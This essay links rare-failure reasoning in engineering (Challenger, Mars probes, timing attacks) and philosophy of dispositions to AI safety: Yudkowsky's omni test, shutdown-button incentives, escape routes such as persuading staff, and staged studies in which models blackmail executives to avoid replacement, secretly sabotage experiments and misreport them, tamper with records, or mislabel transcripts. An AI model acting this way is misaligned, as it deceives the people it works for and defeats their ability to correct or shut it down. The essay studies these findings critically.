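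Littlewood and Strigini warn that a test predicts reliability only if the testers choose inputs as the eventual users will. The reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to convert one site's figure into another's. In Brady and colleagues' own experience of software development, a team's tests soon stop finding much, but when another tester takes over the program, important faults often appear quite quickly. The first team has removed only the faults that its own way of testing could reach, and the rest remain until somebody uses the program differently.

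Ground tests of a spacecraft can miss failures that develop only in flight. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer mission in September 1992 and lost contact with the spacecraft 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve throughout the journey, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay by Yudkowsky, notes that a vacuum chamber on Earth could not have reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity. The essay does not suggest that anyone had foreseen the leak and decided to accept it.

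NASA knowingly accepted a problem with the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them without causing an accident. On 28 January 1986, Challenger launched on a morning about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any previous launch. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a gap, and this time a joint failed completely. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

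The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote an appendix to its report. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion meant the joint was not working as intended and could not be used to measure the remaining safety margin. He compared NASA's confidence to that of someone who has survived the first shot at Russian roulette.

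The record was also far too short to justify managers' confidence in it. Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

The O-ring erosion had happened repeatedly, so it was not a rare scenario that engineers dismissed. It is a reason not to treat each harmless occurrence of a failure as further evidence that the failure will remain harmless. Adams's advice does not depend on that reasoning, because it is based on the recorded frequency of failures across many installations, all running much the same programs under much the same conditions.

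### When somebody looks for the trigger

If one input in a million makes a program fail, the chance of hitting such an input is about 0.1 per cent in 1,000 random uses and about 63 per cent in a million. A computer can often make in an afternoon the million tries that would take a person years by hand.

An intelligent attacker may need far fewer tries than someone guessing at random. Yudkowsky describes a machine that checks a password letter by letter and rejects it at the first mismatch. A guess that begins with the right letter therefore takes slightly longer to reject. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ passwords of 20 lower-case letters, so guessing one at random is hopeless. But an attacker who times the rejections can work out each letter in turn, using at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, though each would have to be repeated many times to average out network delays. Yudkowsky adds that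 a more complicated attack of this kind worked against secure web servers in 2003.

An operational profile based on honest customers would not include that sequence of guesses, because it describes what people do when they want the system to work, and an attacker wants it to fail. Researchers have searched for weaknesses in a champion-level Go program much as an attacker would.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thinks that people who care about security should worry even about "harmless failures", which seem to do no damage. For example, companies that didn't want answers to their automated emails often gave a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They presumably assumed that any replies would disappear. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving them. Some were bounced emails that contained the original text, including bank statements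 and information about military bases in Iraq.

Felten describes two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what might arrive at the address and realized some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that nothing good would come of sending mail to a stranger's domain, and stopped without working out the consequences. He prefers the second because it protects people who are not clever enough to foresee the problem.

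Felten's advice is persuasive here partly because a company could easily have used an address at its own domain, with almost no cost and very little risk of breaking anything. When a repair is expensive or dangerous, it is much less obvious that the failure should be fixed anyway. Felten says that not all harmless failures lead to serious trouble, and he gives no figure for how many do.

The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, apply a similar policy to crashes. According to Yudkowsky, they treat any bug that can crash the system as a security flaw, however unusual its trigger. A crash means the code has gone outside its intended limits, and an attacker may be able to exploit the bug to do more than crash the system. The policy therefore relies on a version of premise 3, that a crash in one strange case is a reason to think the code does not generally stay within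 those limits.

Adams's figures do not contradict the policy. They measure how often customers will run into a fault by accident, but someone with a reason to trigger a fault that would occur by accident once in 5,000 years could do so tomorrow. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can supply the input. Nobody can line up four planets, but the rocket's program presumably responds to numbers that represent their positions. An outsider who could send it false numbers could cause the failure even when the astronomical tables show no alignment.

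### When nobody can go back

Adams's advice to wait for trouble assumes that the customer can still install the fix afterwards. Engineers cannot repair an exploded rocket, and they can reach a space probe only by radio.

The *Irretrievability* essay uses Viking 1, a lander that worked on Mars for six years, to illustrate the problem. Its engineers foresaw that they might need to correct mistakes after launch, so they designed the lander to accept new software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

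Yudkowsky concludes that a channel for repairs makes an inaccessible system less dangerous but does not make it accessible, because a failure can destroy the channel. This is a good argument for removing faults before launch, but a weaker one for removing them whenever they appear, since an update meant to fix Viking 1's battery problem ended contact with it. An engineer who had compared the risk of the update with the expected loss from the battery might have left the battery alone, or at least tested the update for longer.

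According to the essay, it is also a mistake to judge a project by its parts. A shoe company can try many designs, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, a probe's operators may recover from dozens of small errors and still lose the mission to one large one. That most failures have been survivable is therefore poor evidence that the next one will be.

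Comparing expected losses can go badly wrong when a failure is final. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions, each of which saves slightly more than 1 per cent of its value at a 1 per cent risk of bankruptcy. Each looks worthwhile on its own. But the chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a bankrupt company cannot make up the loss with later savings. Expected losses are a better guide for a supplier whose losses average out over 10,000 customers than for someone with a single rocket.

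Yudkowsky's essay is mainly concerned with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He argues that engineers can safely test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that this difference alone makes the tests unrepresentative. In the comments, several readers object that people can still learn a lot from weaker systems before the decisive attempt. One commenter says the dispute is about how much of that knowledge will carry over, and that the essay's arguments cannot settle it. That seems right, since Mars Observer shows only that careful preparation can fail. But a case for tolerance would need a value for p, which nobody can supply without knowing how much will carry over, and a mistake here would leave no one to correct it.

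### The shuttle, the word processor and the rocket

Engineers can reasonably leave a fault alone if they understand what triggers it or have a long enough record to estimate how often it occurs. Someone must also recheck that estimate if the system is used differently, no one should be able to gain by causing the failure, and the engineers must be able to recover from it. Finally, the repair must be costly or risky enough to be worth avoiding, because making a cheap, safe repair is more sensible than spending time defending an estimate.

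The shuttle's clock met these conditions fairly well. NASA knew the exact moment of the trigger and controlled the launch dates, and Moses judged that the full repair would put every flight at risk. NASA could make sure that no shuttle was in orbit on New Year's Eve, so it did not have to recover from a failure. The word processor meets the conditions differently. Its developers may not know how often a rare crash will happen, but they can expect an annoyed customer to report it, and they can fix it then. They could not justify waiting if the same crash could let a stranger's document take over the customer's computer.

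For the rocket, the astronomical tables make the estimate about as reliable as an estimate can be. But another team may reuse the code later, as the makers of Ariane 5 did, and an explosion leaves nothing to repair. With months to go before launch, the engineers should therefore correct the program and test the correction. If they find the fault a week before launch, in code that has flown safely for years, they would do better to fly with the fault and repair it before anyone uses the program again.

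## What an agent would do if it had the power

Yudkowsky told the story of the rocket to support a claim about AI. He argues that if a program would do terrible harm once it became all-knowing and all-powerful, it has a bug now, even if it never gains that power. An AI passes his omni test if it would cause no catastrophe after suddenly gaining such power, even if it wouldn't use the power well. Perhaps no design could use unlimited power safely, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI should at least be able to notice that something very strange has happened and stop.

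Engineers cannot run this test, because no machine will become omnipotent. They have to work out from the design what the AI would do with unlimited power. Imagining the scenario helps them find the steps in a safety argument that assume the AI will never learn some fact or have some option. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be very confident of such limits for an advanced AI. The test covers only agents "meant to act in the rich real world", so it presumably excludes a chess program, whose only options are moves on a board.

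### Two ways to pause an AI

Suppose programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in capability and can press a button to pause it. They have to notice the gain, decide that it matters and press the button before the AI does anything harmful. If this takes them ten minutes, an AI whose capability grows by 1 per cent a minute will be about 10 per cent more capable when they press the button. One that doubles its capability every minute will be about 1,000 times more capable, and they may no longer be able to stop it.

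Doubling every minute sounds far-fetched, and Yudkowsky grants that a gain too fast for the programmers to keep up with might seem improbable, especially if nothing like it had happened before. Slower jumps are easier to imagine. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power.

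Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect any gain in capability that no programmer has approved, and pause until someone approves it. The programmers' reaction time then no longer matters. But the AI must recognize the gain, and someone must decide how large a gain should trigger a pause, because an AI that learns becomes slightly more capable all the time. The design therefore still relies on a guess, now about whether the detector will work. That is an improvement, because engineers can test the detector by deliberately giving the AI extra capability, but they can't know in advance how fast a real gain will be.

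Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to lists of rules. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible actions and its designers have forbidden 50 of them. If a new capability adds 10,000 actions, the AI is free to take all of them. If the designers had instead allowed only 50 actions, the AI would still be limited to those 50 until somebody approved more.

### Designing an AI that needs no restraint

The omni test is a special case of a broader rule. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* requires that, by design, an artificial general intelligence and its operators never come into conflict. For example, designers who don't want an AI to use the internet should first ask how to build one that wouldn't use it even if connected, and only then consider leaving the AI unconnected.

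One argument for the principle is that designers are responsible for everything their program computes. If it searches for ways to harm them, they have built something that works against them and, at best, wastes computing power. Arbital compares this to fitting a toaster with a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

A second argument is that if an AI is looking for a way onto the internet, its designers are safe only if they have blocked every route, including any they haven't thought of. The AI might, for instance, send mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, or persuade a member of staff to let it out. According to Arbital, even these examples can't represent the routes people would miss, because people have already thought of them.

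Barriers are still useful as a second line of defense. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but its designers still try to prevent a meltdown. Yudkowsky wants designers to first try to make an AI that would be harmless even if every barrier failed. He then wants them to assume that this has failed too, and to add barriers such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The barriers only have to hold against an AI with realistic powers, since nothing would hold an omnipotent one. According to Arbital, an escape attempt should astonish the designers, and they should find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

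Unfortunately, nobody yet knows how to build the first line of defense. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist. Arbital describes what happens when designers try to remove that reason with special rules:

| What the designers make the AI want | What it then has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| That a shutdown button exists | Prevent people from pressing it |
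| That people press the button if they want to | Stop them from wanting to |
| To shut down after someone presses the button | Build another AI to fetch the coffee |

The self-pausing design has a similar weakness, because an AI with a job to finish has a reason not to report its own gains. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem. Until someone solves it, designers will have to rely on barriers more than the principle recommends. One advantage of a barrier such as a metal cage is that it blocks radio signals whether or not the designers have understood the AI's goals.

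### Unlikely or safe?

Paul, the critic who doubted that one part of an AI would become vastly more capable than the others without being noticed, is probably the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky (2015) also calls Christiano by his first name in another argument on the same website.

The critic asks whether an AI made of many subsystems would have to remain safe if one of them became omniscient while the others did not. He says this would be good but "seems pretty ambitious". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives an example of the trouble such an imbalance could cause. One part of an AI forms beliefs about the world, and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first part instead of doing its job.

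The critic expects that the AI systems designing new ones would notice a huge imbalance. He anticipates the obvious reply that, if a large enough imbalance would make the AI fail, we need a reason to believe the real one will be small enough. He does not find this compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small it has to be.

The answer, apparently from Yudkowsky, is that the AI should detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead of another, then limit the one that is ahead or stop. He adds that the critic often seems convinced that whole classes of problems will be handled without special effort.

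Another commenter noticed that the critic had called the scenario unlikely but had not called it safe. If no mechanism would keep the AI safe in that scenario, its safety depends entirely on the estimate that large imbalances won't occur. The omni test is meant to find that sort of dependence.

The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. An AI that stops when one part gets too far ahead needs a definition of "too far", which the critic believes designers can supply. The AI might as well check for too large a gap if designers can define the limit and the AI can measure the gap. But if designers can't define it, the critic loses his reason for dismissing the worry.

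In December 2015 Yudkowsky compared building a safe superintelligence to building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature could destroy. He thought he and Christiano disagreed because Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor-seeming structural problems add up to disaster, though he warned that he might be caricaturing Christiano.

Christiano can be just as strict when he distrusts an estimate. Comparing approaches to AI that month, Christiano (2015) wrote that people easily conclude that one approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. He therefore preferred to look for an approach that loses nothing in the long run, unless that proves impossible. Yudkowsky similarly distrusts guesses about what an AI can't know or do, and doesn't want its safety to depend on them.

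### The glass that never falls

The omni test assumes that an AI can have a flaw now because of something it would do in circumstances that never arise. Philosophers have discussed the same question about *dispositions*, which are tendencies to respond in a particular way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it, and it remains fragile even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the difficulty that nothing an object actually does ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

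Rudolf Carnap tried to avoid the mystery by tying dispositions to tests. In his account, an object that someone puts into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap accepted that this leaves open whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble. Applied to the omni test, his rule would imply that an AI without great power is neither dangerous nor safe in this respect. Most philosophers found this gap unacceptable, and many instead defined an object as soluble if it *would* dissolve in water.

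A dry sugar lump is soluble presumably because of something about the lump. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that every disposition has a *causal basis*, a property that would combine with the trigger to produce the response. The basis of a glass's fragility is in its structure, and the basis of the Zune's tendency to freeze was the loop in its code. Both exist before anything goes wrong, so an object can have a disposition that is never triggered, just as a program can contain a line of code that has not yet run. The omni test's claim about the present is therefore reasonable if designers can identify something in the AI that would combine with great power to cause harm.

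Lewis (1997) makes the related point in *Finkish Dispositions* that if two glasses from one production line are exactly alike inside, then both are fragile or neither is. Aviation regulators reasoned similarly when they grounded thousands of Airbus aircraft that had never dived.

A glass packed in thick padding won't break if someone strikes the parcel, but most people would say the glass is still fragile and the padding protects it. A Faraday cage might similarly protect people from an AI without making the AI any less inclined to contact the outside world. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the common view of the glass. They say that while it is in the padding, it is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the padding. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an engineer, because both sides agree about what will happen if the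 padding comes off.

### Whether it would still be the same agent

Another objection to the omni test is that an all-knowing, all-powerful AI would be too different from the present one for its behaviour to show anything about the present one. Power changes people, so a treasurer who starts stealing after ten years in the job wasn't necessarily dishonest when she was a clerk.

To illustrate the general problem, Lewis imagines a sorcerer who owns a fragile glass and has resolved to make it tough the instant anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but only because the sorcerer would change it. Until then it is as fragile as any other glass from the same factory. Dispositions that vanish when tested are called *finkish*. Conversely, a glass that isn't fragile might become fragile as soon as it is struck, and so break. The objection treats the AI like this second glass, as something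 that isn't dangerous but would become dangerous if it gained power.

Lewis solves this by imagining the trigger while keeping the causal basis fixed. An object is fragile if it has some property that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the object kept that property for long enough after being struck. For an AI, that means changing only what it knows and can do, while keeping its aims and way of choosing the same. The word "suddenly" in the omni test has roughly this effect, since a sudden gain leaves no time for the slow corruption that ruined the treasurer.

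Suppose a company builds an AI to maximize the number of customers who report being satisfied. While the AI can only answer questions, it answers them politely. With unlimited power, it would submit the reports itself or force people to submit them. Its aim would be the same in both cases. The company could describe the flaw without mentioning unlimited power, because its mistake was telling the AI to maximize reports when it cared about satisfaction. A much smaller gain in power, such as access to the customer database, might expose the same flaw.

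If the flood of new knowledge instead gave the AI a completely different aim, its later behaviour would not reveal a flaw in its current aim, so the objection is correct about such cases. But the AI would still do harm, so it would fail the omni test as Yudkowsky words it, and designers would have good reason to make it stop before using its new powers. The objection therefore weakens the test more as a way to diagnose flaws than as a design rule.

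Lewis's solution also requires distinguishing an AI's aims from its knowledge. A programmer who writes the aim as a separate formula can hold it fixed and imagine everything else changing. If the same parts of a system store both, "the same aims with complete knowledge" may not describe anything definite. Nobody could then predict what the AI would do, so premise 2, which requires a predictable failure, would not be met.

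### Forty men and a shock generator

People also do things in extreme situations that they never do elsewhere, and philosophers have argued about what this reveals about a person's character. Much of the argument concerns an experiment at Yale that Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963).

Forty men aged 20 to 50 came to the university for what they believed was a study of memory. They received $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and a mild-mannered accountant, who was working for Milgram, the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but nearly all the men believed he did.

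At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher objected, the experimenter had four replies to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

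All 40 men in Milgram's experiment continued to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine more stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and the other 26 continued to 450. Milgram had described the set-up beforehand to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 per cent of people would go to the end. According to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would give the maximum shock in a version where the learner demanded to be freed at 150 volts. In that version, 25 of the 40 participants gave it.

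Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some condemned the experiment while they kept pressing switches. Milgram saw a conflict between two deeply ingrained dispositions, one against hurting people and one towards obeying legitimate authority. The men's distress fits this explanation. They still seem to have been disposed against hurting people, as the glass is still fragile in its padding, but the experimenter's orders kept most of them from acting on that disposition.

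### Doris and the virtue ethicists

The philosopher John Doris used such experiments in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that few people have robust traits, meaning traits such as compassion or honesty that they show reliably in many different situations. He allowed that people have narrower traits. For example, someone may be reliably honest in exams and still cheat at cards.

Doris's case depends mainly on how easily the situation changed people's behaviour, and less on how badly they behaved. Scientific American notes that Milgram's 1974 book describes 18 variants of the experiment. In a pilot version where the teacher heard nothing from the learner, almost everyone went to 450 volts. When the two sat in the same room, 40 per cent did. If compassion were a robust trait, moving the learner into the same room should not have made so much difference.

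Doris also drew on experiments with much milder pressure. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those running late. Being late is ordinary, so nobody can dismiss this result by saying the students were in an extraordinary situation.

Virtue ethicists, who think morality is mainly a matter of good character, have several replies. One is that Aristotle never expected virtue to be common, so it is no surprise that most people failed in the experiment, and the 14 men who refused may have had the trait the others lacked. Doris answered that this makes virtue ethics much less useful as an account of how ordinary people behave or could learn to behave.

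Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2002 that the experiments usually tested each person once. To show that a man's honesty is unreliable, researchers would have to watch him in many situations that he thought called for honesty. Milgram's variants compared different groups of people, so they show how much the situation matters on average, but not how consistent any one person is.

Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that Doris misunderstood virtue. He treated compassion as a tendency to produce one typical kind of behaviour, whereas the ancient philosophers thought character lay in how a person weighed all the reasons in a situation. Milgram's subjects had several reasons to weigh. They had promised to help, a scientist had assured them that the shocks did no lasting damage, and the learner had apparently volunteered. In her view, a subject who weighed these reasons badly still had a character, but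 a flawed one.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) thought, more specifically, that people lose confidence in their own moral judgment when others seem not to share it, and that they dread the embarrassment of confronting someone. This weakness could explain several of the famous experiments without implying that people have no character. The explanation is also more useful because it predicts where else people will fail. They should do badly when refusing means contradicting a confident person face to face, and better when somebody else objects first.

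### Defect or pressure?

Some failures under pressure reveal nothing about the thing that fails. In an example from Lewis, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man hates styrofoam so much that he tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A dish struck near him would end up in pieces, but it isn't fragile, because he does the breaking. If Milgram's experimenter had grabbed a man's hand and forced it onto the switch, we would have learned nothing about the man from the shock. But the experimenter only spoke, and his words could work only through something in the men themselves, so their obedience did reveal a disposition.

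Whether that disposition is a defect depends partly on how much pressure it took. Steel breaks under enough force, but we don't call it fragile because it doesn't break easily. By this measure, Milgram's experiment counts against the men, since the experimenter could not punish them and they would have lost nothing by leaving. But Milgram lists pressures that are harder to see, including Yale's reputation, the lack of time to think, and uncertainty about what a psychologist is entitled to demand.

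How much a failure reveals about one person also depends on how many others would fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of men are unusually cruel and would always go to 450 volts. If the students had been right that only 1.2 per cent of ordinary men would do so, then learning that a man had gone to the end would raise the probability that he was cruel from 1 per cent to about 46 per cent. If 65 per cent of ordinary men would do so, as in the experiment, the probability rises only to about 1.5 per cent. A test that most people fail does little to distinguish one person from another. It can still reveal a weakness that nearly all of them share, and anyone designing an army or a hospital should not depend on ordinary people to refuse bad orders.

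We judge people against other people because nobody chose how to make them. The builders of a machine can choose the standard it has to meet, and if they need one that never gives in, the fact that most machines would is no excuse. This also matters for evaluators who test AI models under pressure, since a model may behave no worse than other models and still be unfit for the job.

In the omni test, unlike in Milgram's experiment, nobody orders the all-powerful AI to do harm or hurries its decision. The test is closer to a story in Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. The ring only removes the risk of getting caught, and what Gyges does with it suggests that this risk had kept him honest. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI has even less excuse than Gyges, because it also knows everything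 and so cannot do harm by mistake. If an AI with that power and knowledge would hurt people while keeping the aims it has today, then only a lack of power or knowledge is keeping it harmless now.

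## What staged tests show about AI models

In a *staged test*, evaluators put a real AI model in an invented situation designed to bring out a particular behaviour. They write the instructions, emails and files that the model receives, and simulate the results of its actions. The most alarming results come from tests of *agents*, AI models that can answer questions and also act on a computer, for example by sending emails or editing files.

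### The blackmail study and its successor

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for when an agent harms the people it works for in pursuit of a goal. The researchers gave models access to the email of an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

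The researchers tested 16 models from several developers and found harmful behaviour across the group. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The set-up pushed the models towards blackmail, because the researchers instructed each one to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals and left it few other ways to prevent its replacement.

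The Decoder reports that explicit instructions against the harmful behaviour made it less common but did not end it, and that the models behaved mostly safely only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with new scenarios and 14 newer models from six developers. An AI auditor played the human characters. Three of the four studies ran each model 20 times, and a second AI sorted the transcripts. The fourth, the labelling study, used 90 single questions per model.

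| Failure | Invented situation | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and the project's leader overrules it | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1. The other ten models never did |
| Assisting fraud | A founder who is closing his start-up wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself | DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in 20 of 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did |
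| Mislabelling | A model must grade a transcript in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds | Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time |
| Coaching a whistleblower | An agent discovers that its company is publishing a misleading safety result | One Claude model steered a nervous employee into raising the matter outside. Direct leaks by the agent were rare, at most 3 of 20 runs for any model |

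In the clearest case of sabotage, Gemini replaced the experiment's essential data with zeros, so the experiment ran normally but did nothing. Gemini then reported success and disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

These failures are less regular than the Zune's, which happened every time the triggering date came. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it refused to send the misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different behaviour. Premise 2 therefore has to be looser for AI models: in scenario S, the model does X with some probability, which evaluators can estimate by repeating the test. Twenty runs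 give only a rough estimate, since a model that never misbehaves in them could still have a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

### What a transcript can establish

Someone who reads a transcript of a model blackmailing an executive might conclude that the model can do this, that it does so at some rate in real use, or that whatever caused the blackmail also affects the model's behaviour in ordinary use. People who argue about staged tests often defend one of these conclusions with evidence for another.

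One transcript is enough to show that the behaviour can occur, even if the emails were contrived. Someone should still check that the evaluators did not effectively instruct the model to do it.

How often a model misbehaves in use depends on how often a situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in that situation. If a model attempts blackmail 96 per cent of the time in a situation that arises once in 10 million conversations, users will see about one attempt in 10 million conversations. A staged test measures only the second factor. Lynch and colleagues also searched for striking failures and adjusted their scenarios by testing them on particular models, so they warn readers against using the rates to rank models.

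To measure how often a failure really happens, researchers need records of what models have done, and even then they can easily choose the wrong denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

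Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. That rate is low partly because Claude had no internet access in most of those transcripts and so could not have attacked anyone outside. A second count, three in 141,000, is one in 47,000. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the transcripts came from tests, training and similar work, and the models in the four incidents ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

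The cause is harder to establish, because researchers have to change one suspected cause and leave everything else the same. Lynch and colleagues did this in the labelling study. Each transcript showed a Claude model refusing, on ethical grounds, to help with either an experiment meant to distress AI systems or the surveillance of citizens. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the right answer was always no. But the grader also read that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way.

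The researchers then reversed that sentence to say that the training would discourage compliance. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6 to 16.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the stated use of the label must have affected the answers.

Confusion about the word "compliant" explains part of the result. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 6.7 per cent of the time, though about three-quarters of its answers had no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. But when the researchers kept the original definition and added an official option to decline, several Claude models still chose the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases.

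The models let the consequences of a label influence which label they give. That cause can be described without mentioning any particular transcript, so the result is fairly good evidence for premise 3. The effect also appeared in a longer task, in which the model conducted an audit before grading it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten audits with the original wording, and none of three models did so in 30 audits with the reversed wording.

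It is less clear how far the flaw extends beyond moral questions. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Four models from other developers had error rates of 1.1 to 14.4 per cent on the original task, but nobody had searched as hard for subjects that might sway them.

### The chimpanzee that signed "water bird"

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, repeats the mistakes of 1960s research on ape language. In that decade, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas. Summerfield and his colleagues work at the UK AI Security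 Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the risk of scheming seriously.

The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive signs without asking how often an animal might produce them by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to talk to a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, which suggested that he kept signing until somebody gave him one.

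Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theory in the AI research. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. When the model then found that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A simple explanation is that it was following the instruction. Such a test may show that the model can do this (a *capability*) without showing that it tends to do it unasked (a *propensity*).

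This criticism is less damaging to the 2026 study than to its original target. Lynch and colleagues ran each agent scenario a fixed number of times, reported the models that behaved well and published the transcripts. The 2025 study also had a kind of control, because it tested the models without a threat or a conflict, and they behaved much better.

But even with that control, the models may still have been continuing a familiar plot. When a doomed employee discovers the boss's secret, most readers can guess what happens next. A better control would keep the threat to the model but hide the affair among hundreds of boring messages. This matters for premise 3 because a model that continues plots is dangerous mostly in situations that resemble fiction, while one that responds to threats to its goals may also misbehave in an ordinary office. Under either explanation, an agent with a working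 email account would send the blackmail threat to an actual person.

### Asking a model what it would do

Other safety tests are closer to questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of possible answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the model's answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave.

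In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would receive a cheerful email about the new version, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that the email meant its own retirement and that it could copy itself. The agent also acts through a *scaffold*, the software that gives it information and carries out its commands, and it may take hundreds of steps instead of giving one answer.

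According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire assumes that the answers carry over to a model with a scaffold and that behaviour carries over from some situations to others. They grant that the evidence against the first assumption is still preliminary.

The blackmail and sabotage tests mostly avoid the problem with scaffolds because they give the model tools and let it act. But they still have the problem with situations, since a model may respond differently to an invented company with one dramatic secret than to a real company without one.

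### Who chooses the inputs?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI models' behaviour on strange inputs shows little about superintelligent AI, because there is no reason to expect anyone to choose its inputs to make it fail. Their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published by their company Mechanize, replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that cites the blackmail results and the odd behaviour of models under attack. The three also point out that millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that its training did not include, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

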